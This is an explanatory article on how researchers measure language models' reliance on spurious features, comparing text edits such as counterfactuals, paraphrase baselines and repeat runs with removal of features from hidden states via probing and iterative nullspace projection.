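# Measuring Reliance on Spurious Features in Language Models: Changing the Text versus Removing the Feature from Hidden States

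## What a spurious feature is and what it means for a model to rely on one

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of a text that correlates with the correct label in a model's training data but does not by itself justify that label. Language models that classify text can score well by using such features, and a test set collected in the same way as the training set usually doesn't reveal this because it contains the same correlation. Researchers check for the problem with two kinds of test. One changes the feature in the text and measures how the model's output changes. The other keeps the text the same but deletes information about the feature from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to its answer, and again measures how the output changes. The two tests sometimes disagree about the same model and feature, so we need to define exactly what each one measures.

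A few spurious features recur in this research. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a model can answer yes whenever the second sentence repeats the words of the first, or answer that the sentences contradict each other whenever "not" or "nobody" appears. A toxicity classifier can flag a comment because it mentions a religion or an ethnic group, and a sentiment classifier can likewise mark a sentence as negative because of whom it is about. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, and kept ten that passed a statistical check. Six of the ten contained words for demographic groups.

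The definition says "by itself" because a spurious feature can still affect the label in combination with the rest of the input, as negation often does. "A man is not sleeping" contradicts a premise about a man asleep and follows from a premise about a man running a race, so the word "not" doesn't determine the label without the premise. The word "excellent" in a film review is correlated with positive labels, and it would count as spurious under Ravuru and Srivastava's purely statistical definition, in which an attribute *a* and a label *y* form a spurious pair whenever P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Hardly anyone would call it a shortcut, though, because a positive label means that the review praises the film.

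Their own results on two sentiment datasets partly support this. They tested 13 such word features on BERT, an early and much-studied language model from Google. Rewriting the reviews to remove the feature while keeping the sentiment changed the output by less than one percentage point on average. This is not very surprising, because an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave some praise in it. Statistics can identify candidates, but someone still has to judge from the task which of them are spurious.

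### Natural language inference and its two large datasets

The overlap and negation examples both come from natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Nearly all its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and for 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for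 Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. They were collected in much the same way, but the premises come from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a clear example of the overlap shortcut. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and contains every word of it. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, giving "The actor was paid by the judge", the premise still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it. A model that only checks for shared words predicts "entailment" in both cases.

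MNLI gives such a model little reason to do otherwise. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that break it. Even the exceptions teach less than they might: 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can get those right with a negation shortcut instead. All these pairs together make up well under 1% of the training set, so the count says more about which way the evidence leans than about how strongly a model will learn from it. (HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built, includes many pairs on which the overlap rule fails.)

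Negation is more weakly associated with the contradiction label in MNLI. Williams and colleagues found negation in 31% of the development pairs, and 48% of those pairs are labeled contradiction, compared with roughly a third of all pairs.

### How annotators leave clues behind

An annotation artifact is a spurious feature that comes from the way annotators wrote or labelled the examples. The term goes back to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which tested a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. The task makes no sense without a premise, yet a simple classifier that treats each hypothesis as an unordered collection of words and word pairs got 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. It got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets. In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in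 Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a neural classifier, which reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten inference datasets tested.

The instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers partly explain these patterns. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Gururangan and colleagues found the same strategies throughout the data. Workers made true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, possible sentences by adding a purpose, and false sentences by negating something or saying the person was asleep. Some true sentences look like the premise with words removed,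 which is where the overlap shortcut comes from. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses are wholly contained in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The traces are easy to count. Poliak and colleagues score a word *w* for a label *l* by p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of the hypotheses containing the word that have the label. In December 2025 Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, computed this share for word pairs across the SNLI training set:

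| Word pair in the hypothesis | Label it goes with | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | contradiction | 1.00 | 1,784 |
| is sleeping | contradiction | 0.86 | 3,737 |
| a human | entailment | 0.93 | 1,236 |
| are outdoors | entailment | 0.89 | 1,214 |
| tall human | neutral | 1.00 | 587 |
| on vacation | neutral | 0.92 | 403 |

The labels can be correct even when a dataset contains artifacts. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. Gururangan and colleagues describe artifacts as a problem with the sample, which is skewed towards certain kinds of sentence. A hypothesis can also indicate its label without an artifact. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, a classifier with no premise can use knowledge about the world to label "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false.

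These figures don't show whether a model given both sentences relies on spurious features. Román Jaimes trained a small language model on SNLI twice, and got 89.4% accuracy with the premise and 61.6% without it. He concludes that any accuracy between chance and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a model given both sentences may get the "nobody" examples right by comparing the sentences, even though the hypothesis alone would have been enough. The 61.6% isn't a firm boundary either, since two older and simpler classifiers did better on the same corpus.

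For more direct evidence about the models, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had succeeded. The best inference model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They interpreted the gap as heavy reliance on artifacts, which may well be right. But the hard examples could be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% would be a high score for a model that ignored the premise, since the hypothesis-only classifier got all of those examples wrong.

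### Present in the data, readable in the model, used in the prediction

A model relies on a feature if changing the feature's value, with everything else the same, would change the model's output. People confuse this with two other claims, that the feature predicts the label in the data and that the feature can be read from the model's hidden states. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

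A model may not rely on a feature even if the feature is strongly associated with a label in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the association between feature and label in MNLI with an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 10.01 for contradiction. By their test, neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more pretraining, relied on this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also found three features for contradiction that BERT uses and RoBERTa does not. Word counts in MNLI could not have revealed this difference, because both models learned from the same data.

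A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. A vector for the whole text, such as an average over its tokens, also counts as a hidden state. Researchers test what hidden states contain with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the model as f, its hidden state for text x at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as g, a function that maps f_l(x) to a guess about the property z. The researcher freezes the model, runs a few thousand texts with known values of z through it, stores the vectors, trains g on some of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about z, but low accuracy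 may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. The probe is trained without using the model's answers, on a task the model was not trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

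Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training inference models on only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, about 70,000 of them. Tense therefore could not help the models tell one label from another. A probe still recovered tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%, compared with 82.9% for a model with the same architecture trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI. Most of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment on the full dataset, starting the same architecture from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

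These were small models of an older type, and the experiment shows that the task did not require tense, which is a little weaker than showing that changing the tense would not affect the trained models' predictions. Even so, it shows that we can't conclude a model uses a feature just because a probe can read it. Probe results are still some evidence of use. Belinkov also reports work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tend to make predictions consistent with a feature when that feature is easy to extract. A good probe result is therefore a reason to test for reliance.

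### The edit effect and the removal effect

A model relies on a feature if its output would change when the feature changed, so a test of reliance has to change or remove the feature. Both tests, editing the text and removing the feature from hidden states, compare two outputs of the same model. Let f(x) be the probability that the model assigns, on input x, to the label associated with the feature, such as contradiction for negation words.

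For the first test, write a second text x′, which is x with the feature changed and, as far as possible, nothing else. The edit effect is the average change over many texts:

edit effect = mean of f(x′) − f(x)

Ravuru and Srivastava use this quantity. When the edit removes the feature, a clearly negative value means the feature had been pushing the model towards its label.

The other test needs the model in two parts. Following the set-up in Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, let h(x) be the hidden state at some layer and c everything the model does after that layer, so that f(x) = c(h(x)). Let r be an operation on vectors that is meant to delete the information about one feature and keep the rest. The altered model is f_r(x) = c(r(h(x))), and

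removal effect = mean of f_r(x) − f(x)

Some studies report the change in accuracy instead of the change in probability. Removing a feature from the hidden state with r should prevent later layers from using it, since it is no longer in the vector. Kumar and colleagues criticize how well existing versions of r work, but they give a practical reason to try removal, which is that nobody knows the right edit for many features. In one of their examples, the gender of a tweet's author is a spurious feature for sentiment, and there is no obvious way to rewrite a tweet to change only that.

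In one pair from SNLI, the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the label is contradiction. If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95, we can ask how much of that probability is due to the word "not".

Simply striking out "not" will not do. The hypothesis would then say that she is taking money, which fits a woman selling sticks, and a model that dropped its confidence in contradiction would be right to. The edit has to lose the negation word and stay false, for instance "A woman is giving all of her sticks away for free". If the model now gives contradiction 0.70, this pair contributes 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 to the edit effect. (These numbers are invented.)

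For the removal effect, the sentence keeps its "not". The model processes the original pair up to the chosen layer, r removes whatever distinguishes negated hypotheses from the rest, and the remaining layers compute the output from the altered vector. If the result is 0.88, the contribution is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07 for the same model, pair and feature. In the edited run, every layer processed new words, including "giving" and "free", whereas in the removal run only the layers after the removal received input that differed from the original run.

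## Testing reliance by changing the text

To measure an edit effect, a researcher first has to define the feature precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a text has it. "Negation in the hypothesis" might mean that the hypothesis contains a word from a fixed list, such as "not", "never" or "nobody". The edit produces a minimal pair, two texts that differ in that feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Before the pair is used, someone has to check that the feature has changed and that the edited text has the intended label. The model then classifies both texts, and the researcher compares the outputs over many pairs.

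Researchers usually summarise the comparison in one of two ways. The flip rate counts changes in the predicted label:

flip rate = pairs where the predicted label changes / all pairs

The mean probability shift is the edit effect defined above. The bamboo-stick pair contributes −0.25 to this mean but doesn't count as a flip, because contradiction, at 0.70, was still the most likely label. The flip rate also ignores direction. Suppose a two-label classifier's probability for one label rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on half the pairs and falls from 0.55 to 0.45 on the other half. Every prediction flips, but the mean shift is zero. The model is unstable, though the edits don't shift its predictions towards either label on average. Some real models behave a bit like this.

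### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

The bamboo-stick edit was label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in the model's output is evidence that the model relies on the negation word.

A label-changing edit keeps the shortcut but changes the meaning slightly so that the correct answer changes. With the same premise about a woman selling sticks, the hypothesis could become "A woman is not giving all of her sticks away for free". It still contains "not", but now it follows from the premise. A model that understands the sentences should switch to entailment, while a model that relies on "not" may stay with contradiction. The result is less specific than that of a label-preserving edit, because a model can miss the change in meaning for reasons unrelated to negation, and it can also get the new label right while "not" still raises the probability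 it assigns to contradiction.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise labelled film reviews so that the opposite label would fit, keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. For natural language inference, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs, leaving the other unchanged. The original examples and their revisions form the counterfactually augmented data. The idea is that a word like "horror", which may appear more often in bad reviews in the original data, stays in the text when the label flips. It would then appear about equally with both labels in the combined data and stop being useful as a shortcut.

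A recurrent network trained on about 1,700 original reviews had 79.3% accuracy on original test reviews but 55.7% on the revised versions, not much better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training BERT on the originals and revisions together raised these scores to 88.5% and 95.1%. But the revised reviews have regularities of their own. A simple linear classifier trained only on revisions scored 91.2% on other revisions and 58.3% on original reviews, so high accuracy on edited text doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

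Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits only for testing. A contrast set is a test example together with a few close variants, most of which have a different correct label. Experts on each of ten datasets, often the people who had built it, wrote the variants by hand. Models did worse on the variants than on the original test sets, by as much as 25%. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. Its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it got every member right, was 77.8%. Consistency is more demanding than accuracy because a model that follows a shortcut will still get some members of most sets right.

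People who write edits, whether for training or for testing, change only the features they think of. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that training on the edits helps mainly with the kinds of feature that the editors changed, and can make the model neglect other features that are equally valid. This training can even strengthen a shortcut. For example, if editors often create contradictions by inserting "not", the word will be more strongly associated with contradiction in the augmented data than in the original data.

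### Replacing the premise with a random one

Hand-written edits are expensive. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, instead produce label-changing edits automatically by replacing a pair's premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the correct label is nearly always neutral, but the hypothesis keeps any artifacts its author left in it. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test uses only the pairs for which the model first predicted entailment or contradiction, with five random premises for each, and the score is the percentage of predictions that change. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone would never change its prediction, so it would score zero.

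The method assumes that random pairs are unrelated, so Elazar and colleagues labelled 50 by hand for each dataset. The assumption held for all 50 MNLI pairs, but only 70% of the SNLI pairs were neutral, so they dropped SNLI. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman doing something, and SNLI's annotators treated the two sentences as about the same person where they reasonably could. A random premise about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground.

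The scores differed a lot between datasets. Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI scored between 46.9% and 81.8%, so even the best kept its answer for nearly a fifth of the random premises. On three reading-comprehension datasets, where the input is a passage and a question, models scored above 95%. Yet the artifacts were stronger in those datasets, where a model given only part of the input beat the most common answer by 32 to 71 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points on MNLI. These gaps are only roughly comparable, because picking an answer out of a passage is a different task from choosing among three labels. Still, the results are good evidence that we can't infer a model's reliance from the artifacts in its training data.

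The score also depends on how the model learned the task. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 92.9% on MNLI when its prompt had instructions and no examples. The score fell to 66.0% with one example of each label in the prompt and to 62.0% with three of each, although accuracy on ordinary test pairs went up.

A high score shows that the model uses the premise, but not that it understands it. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share most of their words could score close to 100%. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so the model would change its answer because of the low overlap alone. To improve the models, they added randomly paired examples labeled "neutral" to the training data, and one model's score rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. Given what Joshi and He found, I wouldn't conclude much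 from an improvement on the same kind of edit used in training, especially one that a word-overlap rule could also produce.

Editing the text can also reduce reliance on a shortcut without retraining the model. In October 2026, Matton, Picard and colleagues proposed averaging a model's predictions over versions of a text with different values of the shortcut, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*.

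### Automating label-preserving edits

To test whether a model uses a particular feature, we need edits that change that feature without changing the label. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this procedure in August 2026, from proposing features to testing them.

1. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For negation, the code checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list.
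2. A program removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The association has to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of patterns tested, the odds ratio has to be at least 1.5, and both results have to hold again on data set aside for the purpose. On MNLI, 625 suggestions shrank to 172 distinct patterns, from which the procedure selected the ten with the best combined scores.
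3. A quick screen looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the model predicts that label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next step. All ten did.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern and keep the label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited text without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
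5. A paired t-test compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A feature counts as used if the average drop is more than three percentage points and is significant at the 1% level.

By this test BERT relied on nine of the ten MNLI features and RoBERTa on six, with the same verdicts for all three training runs of each model. None of the 13 sentiment features mentioned earlier passed. Six of the MNLI features give a good idea of the results:

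| Feature | Associated label | Pairs tested | Mean shift on BERT, in points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
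| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

The last row shows the feature with the odds ratio of 10.01. The test's failure to detect an effect here is weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong association, because the mean shift is about as large as the one for negation words. This feature was tested on 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation words, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It would be more accurate to call this feature undecided.

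The three features that only BERT relied on are better evidence, since both models received the same edited texts. RoBERTa's shift for the fifth feature in the table was almost exactly what chance would produce (p = 0.91). For the other two, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, on 75 and 47 pairs, so RoBERTa may also rely on them, but less than BERT does.

The procedure also doesn't separate the effects of different features well. When a text has several of the ten features, GPT-4o removes as many as it can in one edit, and the procedure attributes the whole shift to each feature removed. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the result is therefore an upper bound on what each feature contributes. The fifth feature never occurs without the fourth, because "no" and "none" are on the list of negation words, so the −6.8 may just be the effect of negation again. Three of the nine confirmed features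 are different measures of word overlap, and most of the rest involve negation or similar words, so the nine aren't evidence of nine separate shortcuts.

A stricter version of the test on the CivilComments toxicity data removes one feature and keeps the others. One of the ten features, interjections and exclamations, failed this version on BERT (p = 0.068), although removing it along with other features had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 percentage points.

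### When an edit changes more than the feature

An edit that removes the feature can still give a misleading measure of reliance if it also changes something else that matters. The most serious problem is accidentally changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person review 100 edits that had passed both automatic checks. By a strict count, 49 of the 50 from CivilComments and 45 of the 50 from MNLI kept their label. The five doubtful MNLI edits softened or narrowed the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely", which can move a contradiction towards neutral.

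Five in 50 could matter because the effects are also small. If one edit in ten changes the correct answer, and a model that does not rely on the feature correctly lowers its probability by 80 points each time, the mean shift would be 0.1 × (−80) = −8 points, about the figure for negation. This is close to a worst case, since all five edits are acceptable under a more lenient reading. Still, it suggests that studies with effects of this size need to check more than five edits per feature, the number checked in the audit.

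A label check also misses changes of degree. When GPT-4o removed words like "idiot" and "stupid" from comments, BERT's probability of "toxic" dropped by 67 points, the largest effect of any feature in the study. BERT may depend heavily on those words. But a comment without its insults is often milder even if it still counts as toxic, and some drop in confidence would then be reasonable. (It's also debatable whether insults are a spurious feature of toxicity in the first place.)

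Word overlap, the first feature in the table, is especially hard to edit in isolation. It is present in 88.5% of entailed MNLI pairs, and common words such as "the" and "is" count towards it. Getting down to two shared words while keeping the entailment usually means rewriting most of a sentence, so the instructions to GPT-4o rule out simply substituting synonyms and allow edits that are somewhat less than minimal. The new pair may therefore be harder to understand, and a model that ignored overlap could still assign entailment a lower probability. An edit that changes the label isolates the effect of overlap better. For example, swapping "the judge" and "the actor" changes the answer without changing the overlap. Many examples in HANS work this way.

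Audits of hiring decisions often change an applicant's name to signal another gender or ethnicity, but a name also hints at age and social class. Most readers would guess that a Dorothy is older than a Madison. If the output changes after such a swap, any of these could be the cause. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of individual names' quirks, but it doesn't help if the groups of names suggest different ages or classes on average. People can edit text more carefully than a name-swapping program can, as they did for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, but they still have to change the words to express a different gender or opinion.

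Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit changes the wording as well as the feature. They call such an edit a compound treatment, a term borrowed from causal inference. A researcher can make a patient female by changing a pronoun, writing "female" or choosing another name, and a model may respond differently to each. "The effect of gender on the output" is therefore not a single well-defined quantity. Researchers can still test whether the edit changes the output more than an edit to the wording alone.

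### Subtracting the effect of harmless rewording

The first result in *Compared to What?*, published in May 2026, shows that counting changed answers without a comparison can overstate a model's reliance on a feature. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 patient descriptions from a set of medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original description, leaving the gender as it was, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about seven patients, isn't statistically significant.

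The rate under rewording is the benign-edit baseline. For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. So they measure the fraction of tokens each targeted edit changes, then have a language model try up to 50 times to paraphrase the same original with a fraction within half a percentage point of that. If no paraphrase comes close enough, they use the nearest one that changes fewer tokens than the targeted edit.

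Each original text *i* now has two edited versions, one with the feature changed and one merely reworded. Let d(a, b) be a measure of how far apart the model's outputs on texts a and b are. The quantity to test is

D_i = d(original_i, feature changed_i) − d(original_i, reworded_i)

If the feature matters more than wording, the average of D_i should be above zero. For d, Yang and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all of the model's answer probabilities. With P for the probabilities on the original, Q for those on the edited text and M for the average of the two, it is

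JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is zero when the two outputs are the same and grows as they move apart. Unlike the flip rate, it registers a change from 0.95 to 0.85. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the mean of D_i is reliably positive. For flip rates, which give one number for the whole dataset, they draw 1,000 random resamples of the texts and count how often the targeted edit fails to produce more flips than the paraphrase.

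An example with invented numbers shows how the subtraction works. To keep the arithmetic simple, d here is the absolute change in the probability of one answer.

| Text | Change after gender swap | Change after rewording | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Without the baseline, we would report that swapping gender changes the output by eight percentage points. Subtracting the effect of rewording leaves one point. The four differences have a standard deviation of about 0.029, so the standard error of their mean is 0.029 / √4 ≈ 0.015 and t = 0.01 / 0.015 ≈ 0.7. With four texts, t would have to exceed 2.35 to be significant at the 5% level. We therefore have no reason to think, from these data, that this model responds to gender more than to wording.

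Yang and colleagues applied the test to an earlier study's claim that language models' medical advice depends on patients' gender and writing style. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Five of the 120 tests were significant, and all five measured the effect of adding expressive language, such as exclamations, on the smaller model. Swapping or removing gender had no detectable effect beyond that of rewording the text.

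Even a test this strict can detect reliance on a feature. When the patient's gender was swapped, the smaller model's answer to "Is this patient male?" flipped in 87% of cases, 84 points above the baseline. That is an easy case, so a second result is more useful. On 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in one model. The effect was clearly significant, even though it added only 0.7 percentage points to the flip rate. Having a direction to test helped, because random instability moves outputs both ways, so it mostly cancels out in a signed average but accumulates in a flip rate.

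The missing baseline matters less for Ravuru and Srivastava than it would if they had counted flips. They test a signed shift against zero, so random sensitivity to wording can't easily produce their result. A systematic effect of GPT-4o's rewriting could produce it, for example if all its edits made the relation between the sentences slightly less obvious. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the sentences while keeping the feature would show how large that effect is.

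A result no larger than the baseline doesn't show that the feature has no effect. The medical tests used only 100 texts and a strict threshold, so they could have missed real effects. A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. If changing a patient's gender changes the advice 15% of the time, the model relies on gender in the sense defined earlier, even if a paraphrase changes the advice just as often, but we can't conclude that gender has a special role.

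### Running the same text twice

A language model's answers can vary even when the text stays the same. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to make the model always choose the most likely answer. A repeat-run control measures this variation by submitting the same text twice.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, May 2026), an audit of emergency triage, included such a control. Five models read descriptions of patients and assigned each an urgency level from 1 to 5. For 9,346 patients, the models also read a second version with the opposite gender and a new first name typical of the same ethnic group. The models changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. For the control, Young and Matthews ran 500 descriptions twice through one of the models, Gemini-3-Flash, and the answers differed in two of 499 valid pairs (0.4%). They conclude that the changes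 in urgency level reflect differences in the input rather than random variation.

That is reasonable for Gemini-3-Flash, although the control ran on a different hosting service from the main experiment. It doesn't follow for the other four models, and another part of the same study suggests it is wrong for some of them. In one condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from each description and made the pronouns neutral, as a possible way to reduce bias. The two versions of a patient differed only in name and gender, so they should be identical in this condition, which makes it a repeat-run control for all five models.

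| Model | Flip rate with name and gender swapped | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For the last three models, apparently identical texts produced about as many flips as the gender swap, or more. Some of this might come from leaving out the patient's age, which could make the urgency harder to judge and the answers less stable. But Nemotron's 43.8% is hard to interpret as a measure of sensitivity to gender when the model's answers change so often even though the text apparently hasn't.

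The direction of DeepSeek's flips shows a gender effect. When the two versions of a patient got different urgency levels, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. With name, age and gender removed, the ratio was 1.00. Young and Matthews also swapped the name for another of the same gender and ethnic group, and DeepSeek changed its answer in 9.9% of cases, with no clear direction (1.02). Changing the gender and keeping the name gave a flip rate of 11.0% and a ratio of 1.57, so an auditor who looked only at flip rates would have found almost no difference between these two edits.

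Repeated runs of the same text are an easier baseline to exceed than paraphrases, because they don't capture the model's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues made both comparisons in their medical experiment, drawing ten answers to each prompt to estimate random variation. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same text. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase.

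## Testing reliance by removing the feature from hidden states

Removing a feature from the hidden states avoids the problems of rewording the text, but the quality of the result depends on how well the removal works. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the procedure that many later studies follow. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, deleting the property should make the model worse at that task.

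With a spurious feature the loss of accuracy is a less useful measure, since a model can become more accurate when it loses a shortcut. It is safer to look at the change in the output itself. To test an inference model for the negation shortcut, a researcher would do the following:

1. Label a large set of examples for the feature. Here a pair gets a 1 if its hypothesis contains a negation word and a 0 otherwise.
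2. Train a probe for the feature on the model's hidden states at a chosen layer. If the probe does no better than guessing, there is nothing to remove and the test ends here.
3. Use the same hidden states and labels to work out the removal operation r.
4. Run the model on new texts with and without r at that layer, and calculate the removal effect.
5. Repeat the test with two controls. One removes random directions in place of the learned ones, and the other gives the feature back to see whether performance recovers.

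According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this test assumes that a probe can decode the property and that the removal takes out only that property. Step 2 checks the first assumption, and whether the second holds depends on the choice of r.

### Four removal operations

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature computes w·h, a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, and compares it with a threshold. If we scale w to length one, w·h is the distance that h extends in the direction of w, and

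h′ = h − (w·h)w

takes that part away. Since w·h′ = 0 for every text, the probe now gives every text the same answer.

A different probe may still succeed. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example in which both coordinates of the hidden state equal the feature's value y, so h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use only the first. The projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value. (Elazar and colleagues stop within one percentage point of that guess.)

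The removal needs to be repeated because removing one probe direction can leave the feature recoverable from the hidden states. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 1. On the bit-string task, one pretrained model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction and almost all of it after the full iterative removal. A study that removes one probe direction and finds no change therefore provides very little evidence about reliance.

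INLP guarantees only that the probes it has already trained will fail. Researchers have to train more linear probes to find out whether any others work. Nonlinear probes can still recover the feature even when a linear one fails. On word vectors for words associated with men or women, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time.

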